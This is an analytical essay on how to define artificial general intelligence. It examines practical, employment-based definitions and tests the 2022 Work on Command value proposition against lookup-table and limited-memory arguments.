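# Defining general intelligence by what a system must be able to do on tasks nobody anticipated

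## Background: why general intelligence is hard to define, and the practical approach

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence is a system's ability to handle many different kinds of problems, including kinds that are new to it. Researchers call a machine with this ability artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested it as the title of a book that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing in 2002. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) credits that book and a conference series that began in 2006 with spreading the term among researchers.

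Researchers have never agreed on what AGI means. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a volume on its foundations, treated defining it precisely as part of what the field studies. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter once collected more than 70 published definitions of intelligence. Goertzel does not find this alarming, since biologists have no precise definition of life either and still study viruses. That comparison is fair for researchers, but it is less helpful to an investor or a customer who has to decide whether a particular machine is general. According to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the term had influenced trillions of dollars in investment by September 2026.

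More research may not settle how to define general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that calling behaviour "intelligent" both describes and praises it. Anyone who defines the word must therefore decide which behaviour deserves praise, and people with different values will decide differently.

### Agents, tasks and narrow systems

An agent is anything that observes and acts on its surroundings, which are called its environment. A robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, and the flat it cleans is its environment. Its task is the work it has to do, such as cleaning the living-room floor. Its goal is the outcome that counts as success, a floor without dust. Engineers often express a goal as a reward, a number that goes up when things go well (perhaps by a point for each gram of dust collected), so that the software can favour actions that increase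 it. Training is the period in which developers adjust the software, using data or trial runs, until it performs well. Deployment is the use of the system afterwards, in this case in somebody's home.

The robot is a narrow system. It may keep sweeping longer than any person would, but it cannot water the plants or look for an earring under the sofa, and it may fail on a thick new rug. A human cleaner could handle any of these with only a sentence of explanation. Goertzel similarly says that a person generally has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system after even a small change in its context or specification.

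Generality is different from skill. Pocket calculators, as Musser remarks, are superhuman but narrow. Generality also comes in degrees. If Anyone Builds It's *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* uses chess as an example. People cannot learn to play it as well as the best machines do, but their ability to learn and solve new problems is far more general than that of the chess computer Deep Blue.

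### Four kinds of definition

Many definitions define intelligence by success across environments. Legg and Hutter equate it with an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", without restricting how the agent is built or what its goals are. Calderonio (2025) discusses this definition alongside several others in *The Start Button Problem*. He observes that such definitions presuppose an agent, something that really acts, and he doubts that a machine qualifies if it must wait for a person to start it.

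Other definitions compare machines with people. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a machine should try to pass for a person in conversation. Psychologists offer more detailed accounts of human ability, from Charles Spearman's single general factor *g* (1904) to Howard Gardner's nine separate intelligences. "Human level" is an awkward standard for machines, because computers multiply far better than people and do many other things worse. Goertzel prefers "human-capable", meaning at least as good as people in every major respect. The psychologists' measures are also hard to validate, because it seems that intelligence tests can only be checked against other intelligence tests, a problem that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace back to the 1920s.

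Another group of definitions concerns how efficiently a system learns. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) defines general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". Pei Wang defines it as adaptation to the environment using limited resources, and François Chollet's 2019 definition is also in this group. A system that knows a great deal can still do badly by this standard if it needed vast amounts of data to learn it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, makes this complaint about current models in Musser's article. He says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better.

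A practical definition of general intelligence is based on the useful work a system can do. How the system learned and whether it resembles a person matter only as far as they affect that work.

The same machine can meet one of these standards and fail another. In 2023 Goertzel applied several of them to large language models, programs such as GPT-4 that learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it. He thought such a model could come quite close to human-capable AGI by the practical standard if it were somewhat better grounded in reality and had the right equipment. By Wang's standard, the models fell well short of people because they could adapt only to fairly minor variations on their training data.

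### From a list of jobs to problems nobody prepared for

The founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s mostly wanted machines with general, human-like intelligence. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, described a later shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which were competent only in particular areas of expertise. He expected general programs to return and use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

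Ten years later, in an anniversary issue of *AI Magazine*, *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) considered what should replace Turing's test, which critics had called too behavioural, too dependent on language and too remote from the physical world. Nilsson's "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" proposed a replacement called the employment test. AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. A long passage from the paper, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, includes Nilsson's sample of jobs from a public listing called America's Job Bank: paralegal, proofreader, computer programmer, roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and he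 replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

Nilsson's premise was that real human-level AI would necessarily allow the automation of most paid tasks. The test relies on the reverse inference, from automated work to intelligence, which is less secure. A company could write one program for proofreading, another for washing dishes, and so on down the list, and this collection of narrow systems would earn a perfect score. Nilsson himself argued against building AI that way. He wanted general-purpose, "educable" systems that would start with a minimal, although extensive, set of built-in abilities and then learn any of thousands of jobs, partly from teachers. But the score counts only the jobs done, regardless of how the systems were built. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a set of lecture slides, Nilsson (2008) asked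 whether some combination of game playing, theorem proving, language understanding and similar skills would add up to human-level AI, and left the question open.

The best-known practical definition of AGI is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's employment test in that systems must do better work than people, not just acceptable work. It is also looser, because it leaves out Nilsson's idea of an educable machine and doesn't specify how a system should acquire its abilities. Nor is it clear whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, which would give three different answers.

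OpenAI has not kept to that wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission without defining AGI. When OpenAI said in September 2026 that its model Astra might mean AGI had arrived or was imminent, Musser could fairly reply that AGI had arrived years before by some older definitions, and that essential faculties were still missing by others.

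Other practical tests replace the list of jobs with a single demanding task. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could go into an average American home and make coffee. Suleyman, in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, proposes giving a system $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Unlike a list of jobs, Wozniak's test puts the machine in a kitchen its designers could not prepare for, even though they knew it would have to make coffee.

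In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2014 survey of the field, Goertzel wrote that a machine with general intelligence ought to cope with problems "quite different from those anticipated by its creators". The warehouse of narrow programs does not meet this requirement, because its owners anticipated every job on the list. But Goertzel did not offer the remark as a test. When he repeated it in 2023, he presented it as one of several points on which he saw reasonably broad agreement in the field, and he did not say how different "quite different" has to be.

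That vagueness matters most for systems with very broad training. In 2023, Goertzel thought language models were still narrow. He believed people overlooked this because the models could handle a wider range of tasks than any single person, even though that range was only a subset of the tasks that appear on the internet. The same year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote that AGI had already arrived, because the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The disagreement is partly about what counts as preparation. Very little that people ask of such a model is unanticipated if a worked example somewhere in the training text is enough, but a great deal is unanticipated if the developers must have had the task in mind.

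### What the practical approach offers and omits

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that a Google DeepMind group led by Meredith Ringel Morris defined AGI by what a system can accomplish, partly because outcomes are easier to measure than inner processes. For example, an engineer can watch a machine repair an engine without having a theory of what it means to understand one.

General intelligence appeals to buyers because it could save them money. Nilsson's slides quote Turing on the universal machine, a single computer that can do the work of any other. Turing wrote that it replaces the engineering problem of building a new machine for each job with "the office work" of programming. But each new job still needs its own program. A machine that could learn new jobs by itself would save much of that expense, and some of the expense of dealing with surprises. Narrow technologies often progress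 quickly on their own tasks and then, as the economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Turing Trap*, "founder when unexpected problems or unusual circumstances arise".

A definition like this requires neither consciousness nor likeness to people. A machine that does the accounts correctly passes whether or not it experiences anything. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who are critical of much writing on AGI, see a possible argument for leaving out likeness to people. Whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results is an empirical question that a definition should not settle in advance.

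Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are less happy with using pay to decide which work counts. They repeat an objection from Morris's group that OpenAI's wording assumes unpaid work is less valuable. That assumption is doubtful even for someone who cares only about flexibility. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, whom they also discuss, finds human flexibility in raising children, haggling at the local market and managing household money, most of which people do without a wage. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also point out that intelligence might include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. A system could do every job on Nilsson's list when told to without ever showing that ability.

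Brynjolfsson worries about the target itself, because machines that replace human labour instead of adding to it could concentrate wealth and power in a few hands. That is a reason to be careful about building such a system, but it doesn't settle whether the definition identifies the right system.

In 2022 Bas Steunebrink, Jerry Swan and Eric Nivel combined the ideas of useful work and unanticipated problems in a "value proposition". They proposed that any system that can take on new work at any moment, in an unconstrained environment, without retraining, must for all practical purposes have general intelligence.

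## The 2022 value proposition, clause by clause

In business, a value proposition is a short statement of what a product will do for the customer. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), in *The Holon System*, wrote one for general intelligence. They regard intelligent machines as tools for automation, and they treat a machine's generality as the measure of how much benefit to expect from it. For all practical purposes, they write, general intelligence is a necessary property of a system that:

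- performs "Work on Command", their name for switching to new work whenever someone asks for it;
- can operate in environments that nobody has artificially constrained;
- can adapt to novel situations, unlike those in its training data, without the manual labour or downtime of comprehensive retraining;
- respects safety constraints;
- is explainable and auditable.

On this wording, a system that meets all five clauses must have general intelligence, and one that misses a clause may or may not have it. However, Steunebrink and colleagues also call their proposal a definition, so it is fair to test each clause against systems that seem intelligent but don't meet it.

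### The factory example

Steunebrink and colleagues begin with an example because people disagree so much about what intelligence means. A system is assembling product X when someone tells it to stop immediately and gives it a specification of product Y. It keeps most of its effectors (the parts through which a machine acts, such as grippers and welding torches) and receives a few new ones. It must then start assembling Y while avoiding certain kinds of defects and waste.

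Suppose X is a desk lamp and Y is a bicycle pump, and the order to stop arrives when a lamp is half built. Work on Command covers this order because the system must respond at any time, not just at the end of a batch. It also covers the specification of the pump, which is a run-time goal, meaning one that someone gives the system while it is operating.

The clause about retraining applies to the new gripper. The system has never used this gripper and must find out how hard it squeezes, but the factory can't close for a fortnight while engineers collect data. Some old knowledge should help, since driving a screw into a pump is much like driving one into a lamp. The instruction about defects and waste is a constraint, which the paper also describes as a negative change to the task. It resembles a safety constraint, but it protects the pumps and the budget instead of the staff.

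The other clauses hardly come into the example. A factory is a highly artificial and constrained workplace, with a flat floor, steady light and parts that arrive in trays. *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning* (Thórisson, 2021) describes a much less orderly physical world, where things can be arranged in far more ways than any learner could list and time passes whatever the learner is doing. The factory would be more like this if a supplier sent slightly bent tubes or a visitor left a bag in the way of the robot arm. The example also doesn't include anyone asking for an explanation. The explanation clause would matter if a pump leaked a week later and an inspector wanted to know why the machine chose that seal.

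### What Work on Command adds to older planning

Steunebrink and colleagues define Work on Command by three features. The system can respond at any time to changes in its task or operating environment, and those changes can include both goals to achieve and constraints to respect. The system can also use all relevant knowledge from earlier tasks "with little effort", though they don't specify how little. Using "all relevant knowledge" is a demanding requirement too, because people who change jobs rarely use everything useful that they learned in the last one.

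Machines that accept goals existed before 2022. The 2022 paper calls Work on Command a special case of "goal-directed operation" and cites as one forerunner STRIPS, a planning program by Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, who later proposed the employment test. Spacecraft engineers adopted goals for practical reasons. According to summaries in *Publications*, a list from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, controllers traditionally sent a spacecraft a sequence of commands with fixed times. This suited simple, predictable missions, in which the craft could respond to most faults by going into a protective "safe mode".

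In goal-based operation, controllers state what they want and leave the method to the software. They can ask for a camera to reach a certain temperature range and stay there for ten minutes, instead of ordering a heater to switch on at 14:05. If the camera is colder than expected, the software runs the heater for longer. The JPL engineer Michel Ingham and his colleagues defined a goal as a constraint on the values of a state variable, such as the camera's temperature, over a period of time.

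Work on Command adds specification, dynamic coupling and responsiveness to this. Specification concerns the language people use to state goals. In Work on Command, this language can express relations at several levels, including relations that the system learned itself and its designers never knew about. If the system learns that a certain wobble in the pump handle comes before a leak, its owner can tell it to keep that wobble small.

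In dynamic coupling, the system stores causal knowledge about the world, such as how long a glue takes to set, separately from any particular task. It then combines this knowledge with its current goals to compute a plan and the signals for its motors. Storing knowledge separately would let the system reuse it from one job to the next, so the fact about the glue would be available for pumps as well as lamps.

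Responsiveness ("responsivity" in the paper) means that the system repeats this calculation immediately when its goals or knowledge change. It would make a new plan if it received a new order or discovered that damp glue needs six minutes to set instead of four.

Some of this existed already. The JPL summaries describe control systems that continuously enforce constraints, including safety constraints, and list autonomous diagnosis of faults among the abilities that newer missions require. In JPL's method, called State Analysis, engineers describe the spacecraft's behaviour in explicit models and design the software from them. Work on Command departs further from this tradition, because Steunebrink and colleagues want the machine itself to build and revise the models behind its plans.

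### Automating the work of automation engineers

The 2022 proposal calls this ambition Second-Order Automation Engineering and presents it as the operational version of Work on Command. Ordinary automation engineering connects a physical process, such as a chemical plant or an assembly line, to a computational model that can predict and control it. Mathematicians used to write these models as equations. More recently, engineers have trained deep-learning systems on large amounts of operating data to produce a "digital twin" of the process, although data scientists still have to prepare the data. With either method, people have to rework the model whenever the product or the conditions change significantly, and the plant may have to stop while they do. Second-order automation would give this job to the machine.

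For this, Steunebrink and colleagues set four requirements for how the system learns. It must adapt on the job to changes in its mission or environment, meet real-time deadlines, generalise from what it already knows, and avoid "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning one task damages performance on others. The factory's machine would learn about pumps while building them and fit each seal before the conveyor moved on. It would reuse what it knew about screws and still be able to make lamps when lamp orders resumed.

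These requirements compete. Finding the best way to grip a tube might take an hour when the conveyor allows four seconds. Under the 2022 value proposition, the system should therefore follow "bounded rationality", which means continually trading the quality of a solution against the time available. The system also needs a model of its own limits, such as its memory, battery life and lifting capacity, or it could choose a plan it cannot carry out.

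Limited memory makes forgetting hard to avoid. Part of the proposed remedy is to favour general knowledge that is relevant across recent tasks. That should protect the machine's knowledge of screws, but it may give less protection to specialist knowledge that nobody has needed for three years. This would matter to a buyer who expects the machine to return instantly to an old product.

The clause about retraining brings these costs into the definition. AI researchers have often ignored them. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) criticises definitions based on the breadth of tasks for counting outputs but not costs. Under the 2022 clause, two machines that can both end up making pumps are not equal if one of them needs a team of engineers for a month each time. The clause covers labour and downtime but still omits electricity and the price of the machine.

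### A fast learner that needs a night's downtime

A machine could be able to learn to build any pump from one demonstration, but have to go offline overnight to do it. It isn't clear whether this machine would satisfy the clause about retraining. It would have downtime but require no manual labour from engineers, and an update that adds one day's experience is arguably not "comprehensive" retraining. The machine fares worse under Work on Command, because it can't respond at any time or adapt on the job.

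It would be harsh to conclude that the machine lacks general intelligence, since people sleep every night and a new employee may need weeks to learn a job. Steunebrink and colleagues could reply that they treat generality as a matter of degree. They also describe intelligence as a process that depends on context and serves goals with time limits. The machine would be good enough for a customer who wants pumps next week, but not for a "just in time" factory, where Steunebrink and colleagues consider downtime critical.

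This reply makes the verdict depend partly on how the owner runs the factory. If the owner bought two of these machines and let one learn while the other worked, production would never stop, but the first pump would still arrive a day late. Each machine would learn just as it did before, so the delay before the first pump is better evidence of the machine's ability than the downtime.

### A capable system that ignores constraints

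A machine might start building pumps within a minute of receiving the specification, but swing its arm through an area where people walk, despite an instruction to keep out. Thórisson defines a task as a set of goals and constraints, and describes constraints as negative goals, so by his definition the machine has failed at its task, however good the pumps are. Work on Command also includes constraints, so it already covers any limit stated in the order. The safety clause adds limits that nobody restates each time. Thórisson's example is a car, whose purposes include keeping its passengers safe as well as moving them.

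It also matters why the machine ignores the instruction. If it can't represent a forbidden area or predict where its arm will go, it lacks an ability that a general system needs. But it might predict the collision and swing the arm anyway because its developers prioritized speed. An engineer who disables a safety guard to meet a quota is reckless, but we wouldn't conclude that she lacks general intelligence. In such cases, the safety clause is mostly about how a system uses its abilities rather than which abilities it has.

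Steunebrink and colleagues see a closer connection between safety and generality. They want systems to be compositional, which means that the properties of a whole can be worked out from the properties of its parts. If each of the arm's movements stays outside the forbidden area, and the rules for combining movements preserve this property, then a new sequence of movements for building pumps will stay outside it too. The researchers also expect a system that can break observations into parts and recombine them to cope better with situations it hasn't seen, so compositionality would support both safety and flexibility.

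This is a plausible reason to build a machine that way, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the machine's model of the world is. If the new gripper is ten centimetres longer than the model records, the machine's proofs will be about a shorter arm than the one it has. The machine must also reject any plan it proves unsafe, or the proof protects nobody.

Safety can also come from outside the intelligent part of a system. One of the JPL summaries describes a procedure by Braman, Murray and Ingham for converting a goal-based control program into a form that existing software can check for safety, including when parts fail. A factory could install a light beam that cuts the power when someone walks through it. The whole installation might then satisfy the safety clause even if the software that builds the pumps had no information about people.

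### A skilled person who cannot explain her skill

People often know how to do things they can't explain. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of riding a bicycle. He could keep his balance without being able to say how, and he notes that a cyclist may even be entirely wrong about how balancing works.

Medical experts have the same difficulty. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer, 2019) reports that when they describe a procedure to novices, they typically leave out about 70% of the decisions needed to complete it. The review also covers interviews with neonatal intensive care nurses. Of the cues these nurses used to diagnose early sepsis correctly, 36%, including "sick eyes", appeared in neither the medical literature nor training materials.

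If the last clause requires people to explain their skills unprompted, these nurses fail it, though they obviously have general intelligence. A looser reading might include them, since the interviewers drew out the missing cues. Zehnder and colleagues also report that structured prompting led surgical experts to describe an average of 22% more steps than when they taught without it. Thórisson is more optimistic and holds that people can consciously inspect even their most deeply trained knowledge. Polanyi thought that a skill can never be fully analyzed, and that concentrating on its parts disrupts the performance. The medical results fall between these two views, because they show that questioning can recover some of what experts know, but not that it can recover everything.

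The clause also combines two requirements. People must be able to understand the reasons for an explainable system's decisions, and someone else must be able to check what an auditable system did. Polanyi noted that observers can identify some of the movements in a skill by studying a performer's motions. A hospital can likewise compare a nurse's decisions with what happened to her patients, whether or not she can explain how she decided. An explanation without a record is less useful to an inspector, since it may be as mistaken as the cyclist's.

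### Intelligence, or what a buyer wants?

The nurses and the reckless engineer suggest that the last two clauses describe a desirable product more than they describe intelligence. Steunebrink and colleagues cite a paper by Thórisson that contains an argument on the other side. His "explanation hypothesis" is that a system must generate explanations to learn generally and without a teacher. When such a learner meets something new, it has to form hypotheses about it. Nobody can work out beforehand which of its old knowledge will be relevant, so it must reason about that at the time. Some of its hypotheses will conflict, and it needs arguments about causes and effects to choose between them. Thórisson counts a coherent set of such arguments as an explanation.

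Thórisson considers the objection that a system might learn generally without reasoning. He answers that any process that weighs separate hypotheses against evidence counts as reasoning, whatever its designers call it. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, but also makes "explanation" a very broad term. He leaves the empirical foundations to future research.

Even if he is right, the clause about explanations doesn't follow. The explanations he means are internal to the learner, and he says that explaining things to others is not his topic. He thinks a rabbit finding its way through a forest learns this way, without explaining anything to anyone. His hypothesis implies that a general machine would contain something worth inspecting, but not that an inspector could get at it.

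Other researchers have drawn the boundary in different places. Morris's group left inner processes out of its definition partly because, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report, people have so little insight into how many AI systems work. A buyer could insist on explanations for the same reason. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) covers only cognitive abilities, leaving out economic value and physical skills. But practical qualities have a precedent. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a 2022 definition by Marcus that requires an AGI to be at least about as reliable as a human being.

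Steunebrink and colleagues write that they take the perspective of "AI as tool" and not "AI as organism", which suggests how they would defend the last two clauses. A factory can't use a machine that may injure its staff or whose mistakes nobody can trace, so such a machine automates nothing, however flexible it is. Steunebrink and colleagues could also cite Thórisson's observation that designers already know what is in a machine with hand-coded knowledge, but know much less about what a machine has learned on its own. An inspector might need to approve the old lamp-making machine only once, but a machine that revises its own model every day would need repeated inspection, so the need for explanations grows as machines become more general.

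This is a good reason to buy only machines that satisfy the last two clauses, but a weaker reason to include those clauses in the meaning of "general intelligence". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, separates definitions that describe or measure AGI from thresholds that control whether a company may deploy a system. Safety and auditability look more like thresholds. The same paper draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea of explication, which means deliberately replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one for a particular purpose. Steunebrink and colleagues are entitled to do this for automation, but their concept would work badly for warning people about dangerous machines. If safety were part of the definition, a highly flexible system that ignored its constraints would not count as generally intelligent, even though people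 would most need to be warned about that kind of system.

The authors also have a stake in the definition, because they present the five clauses as what their own system, Holon, delivers. Aguilera Briones points out that a definition its author profits from is less independent as a public standard, though not necessarily false.

### The stronger claim that generality is Work on Command

Elsewhere in the paper, Steunebrink and colleagues call a system's generality "synonymous" with how much Work on Command it can do. This is a much stronger claim than the value proposition, which allows for generally intelligent systems that fail some of the five clauses. If the two terms are synonymous, a system is general only to the extent that it can perform Work on Command.

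This claim also changes the status of the last two clauses. Constraints remain part of generality because Work on Command includes them, but auditability does not. A machine that switched instantly from lamps to pumps, within every stated limit, would be fully general even if nobody could find out how it did so. The paper does argue that such a machine would have to inspect its own models of the world, but that is a claim about how to build one, and it doesn't guarantee that people could inspect those models too.

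Thórisson's rabbit is a problem for the stronger claim. It learns about new places and dangers by itself, and Thórisson treats generality in learning as a matter of degree, so the rabbit has some of it. But a rabbit can't work to a specification, so its capacity for Work on Command is close to zero. If the terms are synonymous, its generality must be close to zero too. Steunebrink and colleagues could accept this, since a rabbit is an organism and they are defining a tool, but they would then need another word for the flexibility that a rabbit has and a pocket calculator lacks.

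## What it means to call general intelligence necessary

A property is necessary for an achievement if nothing can manage the achievement without it. Being alive is necessary for winning a marathon, so everyone who wins one is alive, but living runners also lose. General intelligence is necessary in the same sense for meeting the five clauses of the 2022 value proposition. Meeting them would prove that a system has general intelligence, but falling short would not prove that it lacks it.

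General intelligence is necessary for Work on Command exactly when Work on Command is sufficient to show general intelligence. Philosophers often use the second wording. They have argued for decades about whether passing Turing's test, or any other behaviour, is sufficient for intelligence, and their arguments also apply to the value proposition.

Failing a task proves little about a system's intelligence, because even a brilliant machine can't assemble a pump with a broken arm. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block adds the case of an intelligent machine that acts stupidly because its programmers made it believe that acting intelligently is against its interests. He separates a disposition, which is what a system would do in given circumstances, from a capacity, which is what it could do if its parts worked and it had suitable motives. The clauses of the value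 proposition mix the two. A system must have the capacity to operate in unconstrained environments, but it must also be disposed to perform Work on Command, so a capable machine that refuses orders doesn't qualify.

If general intelligence is necessary for switching from lamps to pumps on demand, it is also necessary for doing so safely and with good records. Adding the clauses about safety and auditing can only make the claim easier to defend, because fewer systems could serve as counterexamples, but it also makes the claim apply to fewer machines. An argument for the claim can therefore concentrate on Work on Command, open environments and adaptation without retraining.

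### True by definition, or in need of an argument

If Steunebrink and colleagues literally mean that generality is the same thing as Work on Command, then general intelligence is necessary for Work on Command in the way that being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor. Nobody could discover anything from the claim, because it would be true by definition: "generally intelligent" would just mean able to switch to any job on demand.

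Block makes a similar complaint about people who define intelligence as passing Turing's test. They treat one measuring instrument as infallible, which makes it absurd to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether a machine that failed did so for an irrelevant reason. Work on Command is an ability, not the result of a single test, so an examiner could still misjudge whether a machine has it. But on the literal reading, nobody could sensibly ask whether a machine that really has the ability is intelligent.

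A short name for what a factory owner wants to buy is useful to her even if it tells her nothing new. But Steunebrink and colleagues need more than a short name, because they also use the idea of intelligence to criticise other people's machines. They describe a typical machine-learning system as a matrix, or grid, of numbers that its developers fix before deployment. They argue that such a system can't fit any meaningful definition of intelligence, since intelligence intuitively involves timely responses to a changing world. This argument relies on an idea of intelligence that people had before anyone wrote about Work on Command.

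Their paper's description of intelligence could play this role. It describes a process of acquiring and adapting knowledge, with limited resources, to serve goals that have deadlines. This process happens inside a system, whereas Work on Command concerns what the system accomplishes. The claim that accomplishing it requires this process could be false, so it needs an argument.

The value proposition begins with "for all practical purposes", so the argument only has to show that general intelligence is necessary in practice. Someone might imagine a machine that does Work on Command without intelligence but needs more matter than the Earth contains. That machine would show that general intelligence isn't logically necessary, but it wouldn't matter to the factory owner, because nobody could build one to sell.

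### An argument from limited resources

Steunebrink and colleagues don't set out a formal argument, but one can be built largely from their materials:

1. The system responds well to commands from a set so large that nobody could prepare a separate response to each.
2. The system and its developers have limited memory and time.
3. The system must therefore work out most of its responses from a smaller body of knowledge that applies to many commands.
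4. Its surroundings change in ways that this knowledge doesn't cover, and nobody retrains it, so it must revise the knowledge while it works.
5. A system that works out good responses to new commands, from knowledge it can revise, has general intelligence.

The last premise is close to the description of intelligence as acquiring and adapting knowledge, so Steunebrink and colleagues should accept it. People who think general intelligence also requires consciousness, or the ability to choose worthwhile goals, will not accept it. For them, the first four premises show at most that a system must learn.

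The argument also requires commands that differ in ways a single rule can't cover. A lamp factory could offer ten thousand shades of paint, but one rule for mixing paint would be enough to produce them all.

### Block's lookup table

Block described a machine that seems to perform without any intelligence. It holds a typed conversation that lasts an hour. There are only finitely many such conversations, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. A large team of programmers lists every one in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the answers consistent, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

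The machine then only needs to search the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It will respond sensibly whatever the person types, but Block considers it about as intelligent as a toaster, because the programmers thought of all its replies, including any clever puns.

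Block supports this with a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but his games aren't evidence that he is intelligent, because he only passes on other people's ideas. Block denies that this makes every machine's intelligence its programmers'. If programmers build in general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence belongs to the machine, much as a child's intelligence belongs to the child.

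Block extends the design to robots. A camera with a limited number of pixels can produce only finitely many pictures, and so only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given period. Programmers could in principle store a movement for every sequence of sights, sounds and touches. Such a robot could stop making lamps, pick up the new gripper and start on pumps. The programmers could include only safe movements and store a reasonable answer to every "why did you do that?"

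A complete robot table could handle new events, because they would reach the robot through its cameras and microphones, and the table would already hold a response to every possible input. This is a better defence than the two Block gives for conversation, where the objection is that a machine with old recordings couldn't discuss this year's news. He replies that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for 25 years, or could reprogram the machine periodically. Neither reply would help in the factory, where ignorance has serious consequences and the clause about retraining rules out regular reprogramming.

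If Block is right that the robot lacks intelligence, it meets all five clauses without having general intelligence, and the claim of logical necessity is false. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) challenges his verdict. It argues for a rule that the table must not come from conscious beings who act out a response to every input. Software might instead produce the table by automatically transforming a working computer model of a human mind. Anyone who grants mental states to the model should then grant them to the table, which is only a faster version of it. This reply weakens Block's comparison with Jones, because no team of clever programmers came up with the answers. But it depends on granting mental states to the model and on thinking that they survive when software replaces all of its reasoning with stored answers.

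### What limited memory rules out

Another reply accepts Block's verdict but denies that anyone could build the machine. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, remarks Turing made in a 1952 broadcast suggest a reply of this kind, based on the practical limits of storage.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) tries to reconcile two attitudes toward Turing's test. Most philosophers had concluded that passing it is not sufficient for intelligence. Yet if a machine did pass a full test, refusing to call it intelligent would seem, in the words of the abstract, "nothing but our orneriness". Shieber's solution is to ask for statistical proof instead of logical proof. A lookup table that could pass the test is logically possible, but given modest assumptions about how much information a physical object can hold, the chance that one would pass is too small to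 matter.

Suppose a system takes commands through an order form with 20 fields, such as the product, the length of the tube and the type of seal. If each field has 10 options, there are 10^20 possible orders. A table that stored a one-byte response to each order would fit on five million 20-terabyte hard drives. A very large company could buy those, but filling the table at a billion entries per second would take more than 3,000 years.

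Now suppose that three orders arrive in a row. The right response to the third may depend on the first two, because they determine which parts are left on the bench and how worn the gripper is. There are 10^60 possible sequences. The Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms, so even if each response took only one atom to store, the table would need the atoms of about ten billion Earths. If a machine somehow stored 10^40 of the sequences, a sequence that an examiner chose at random would have a one in 10^20 chance of being in the table.

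Making a memorizing machine's store bigger eventually stops helping, because signals take longer to cross it. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) considers how such limits apply to conversation. Shieber's accompanying *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* relates the longest test that such a machine could support to the size and information density of its store.

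This reply defends the value proposition better than it defends a theory of what intelligence is. Block could object that the size of the universe has nothing to do with what the word "intelligence" means. But Steunebrink and colleagues claim only that general intelligence is necessary in practice, so a machine that nobody can build is not a counterexample to their claim.

The count is weak because it assumes that each combination of options needs its own response. If every field could be handled separately, with one small table for seals and another for tube lengths, 20 tables of 10 entries would be enough, or 200 entries in all. A pocket calculator with enough digits is an even clearer case. It can multiply any of the roughly 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers. It can't store a table that large, so it must use a general method, but nobody would call it generally intelligent.

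Limited memory therefore shows that a system must use something more compact than a table, but not that the system is intelligent, because its designers may have supplied the compact method. The premise about change separates the calculator from the machine in the value proposition. If a customer decides that the multiplication sign should mean something else, the calculator is useless until somebody redesigns it. A generally intelligent machine would have to find a new method itself. The argument for necessity is therefore only as strong as the assurance that nobody built in a method for the changes the machine meets.

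### A large set of narrow services

In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler described another way to get general performance. His model of "comprehensive AI services" replaces a single all-purpose agent with many services that each do a limited kind of task. One might design seals, another plan a robot arm's movements, and a third check invoices. A dispatcher could send each part of an order to the right service.

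A fixed set of services would be no better than the warehouse of narrow programs discussed under Nilsson's employment test. Drexler's model goes further because it includes services that develop new services. When a new type of gripper arrives, some services could run trials with it, others could use the results to write control software, and others could test that software. The collection might then meet the retraining clause, even though each service has a narrow job.

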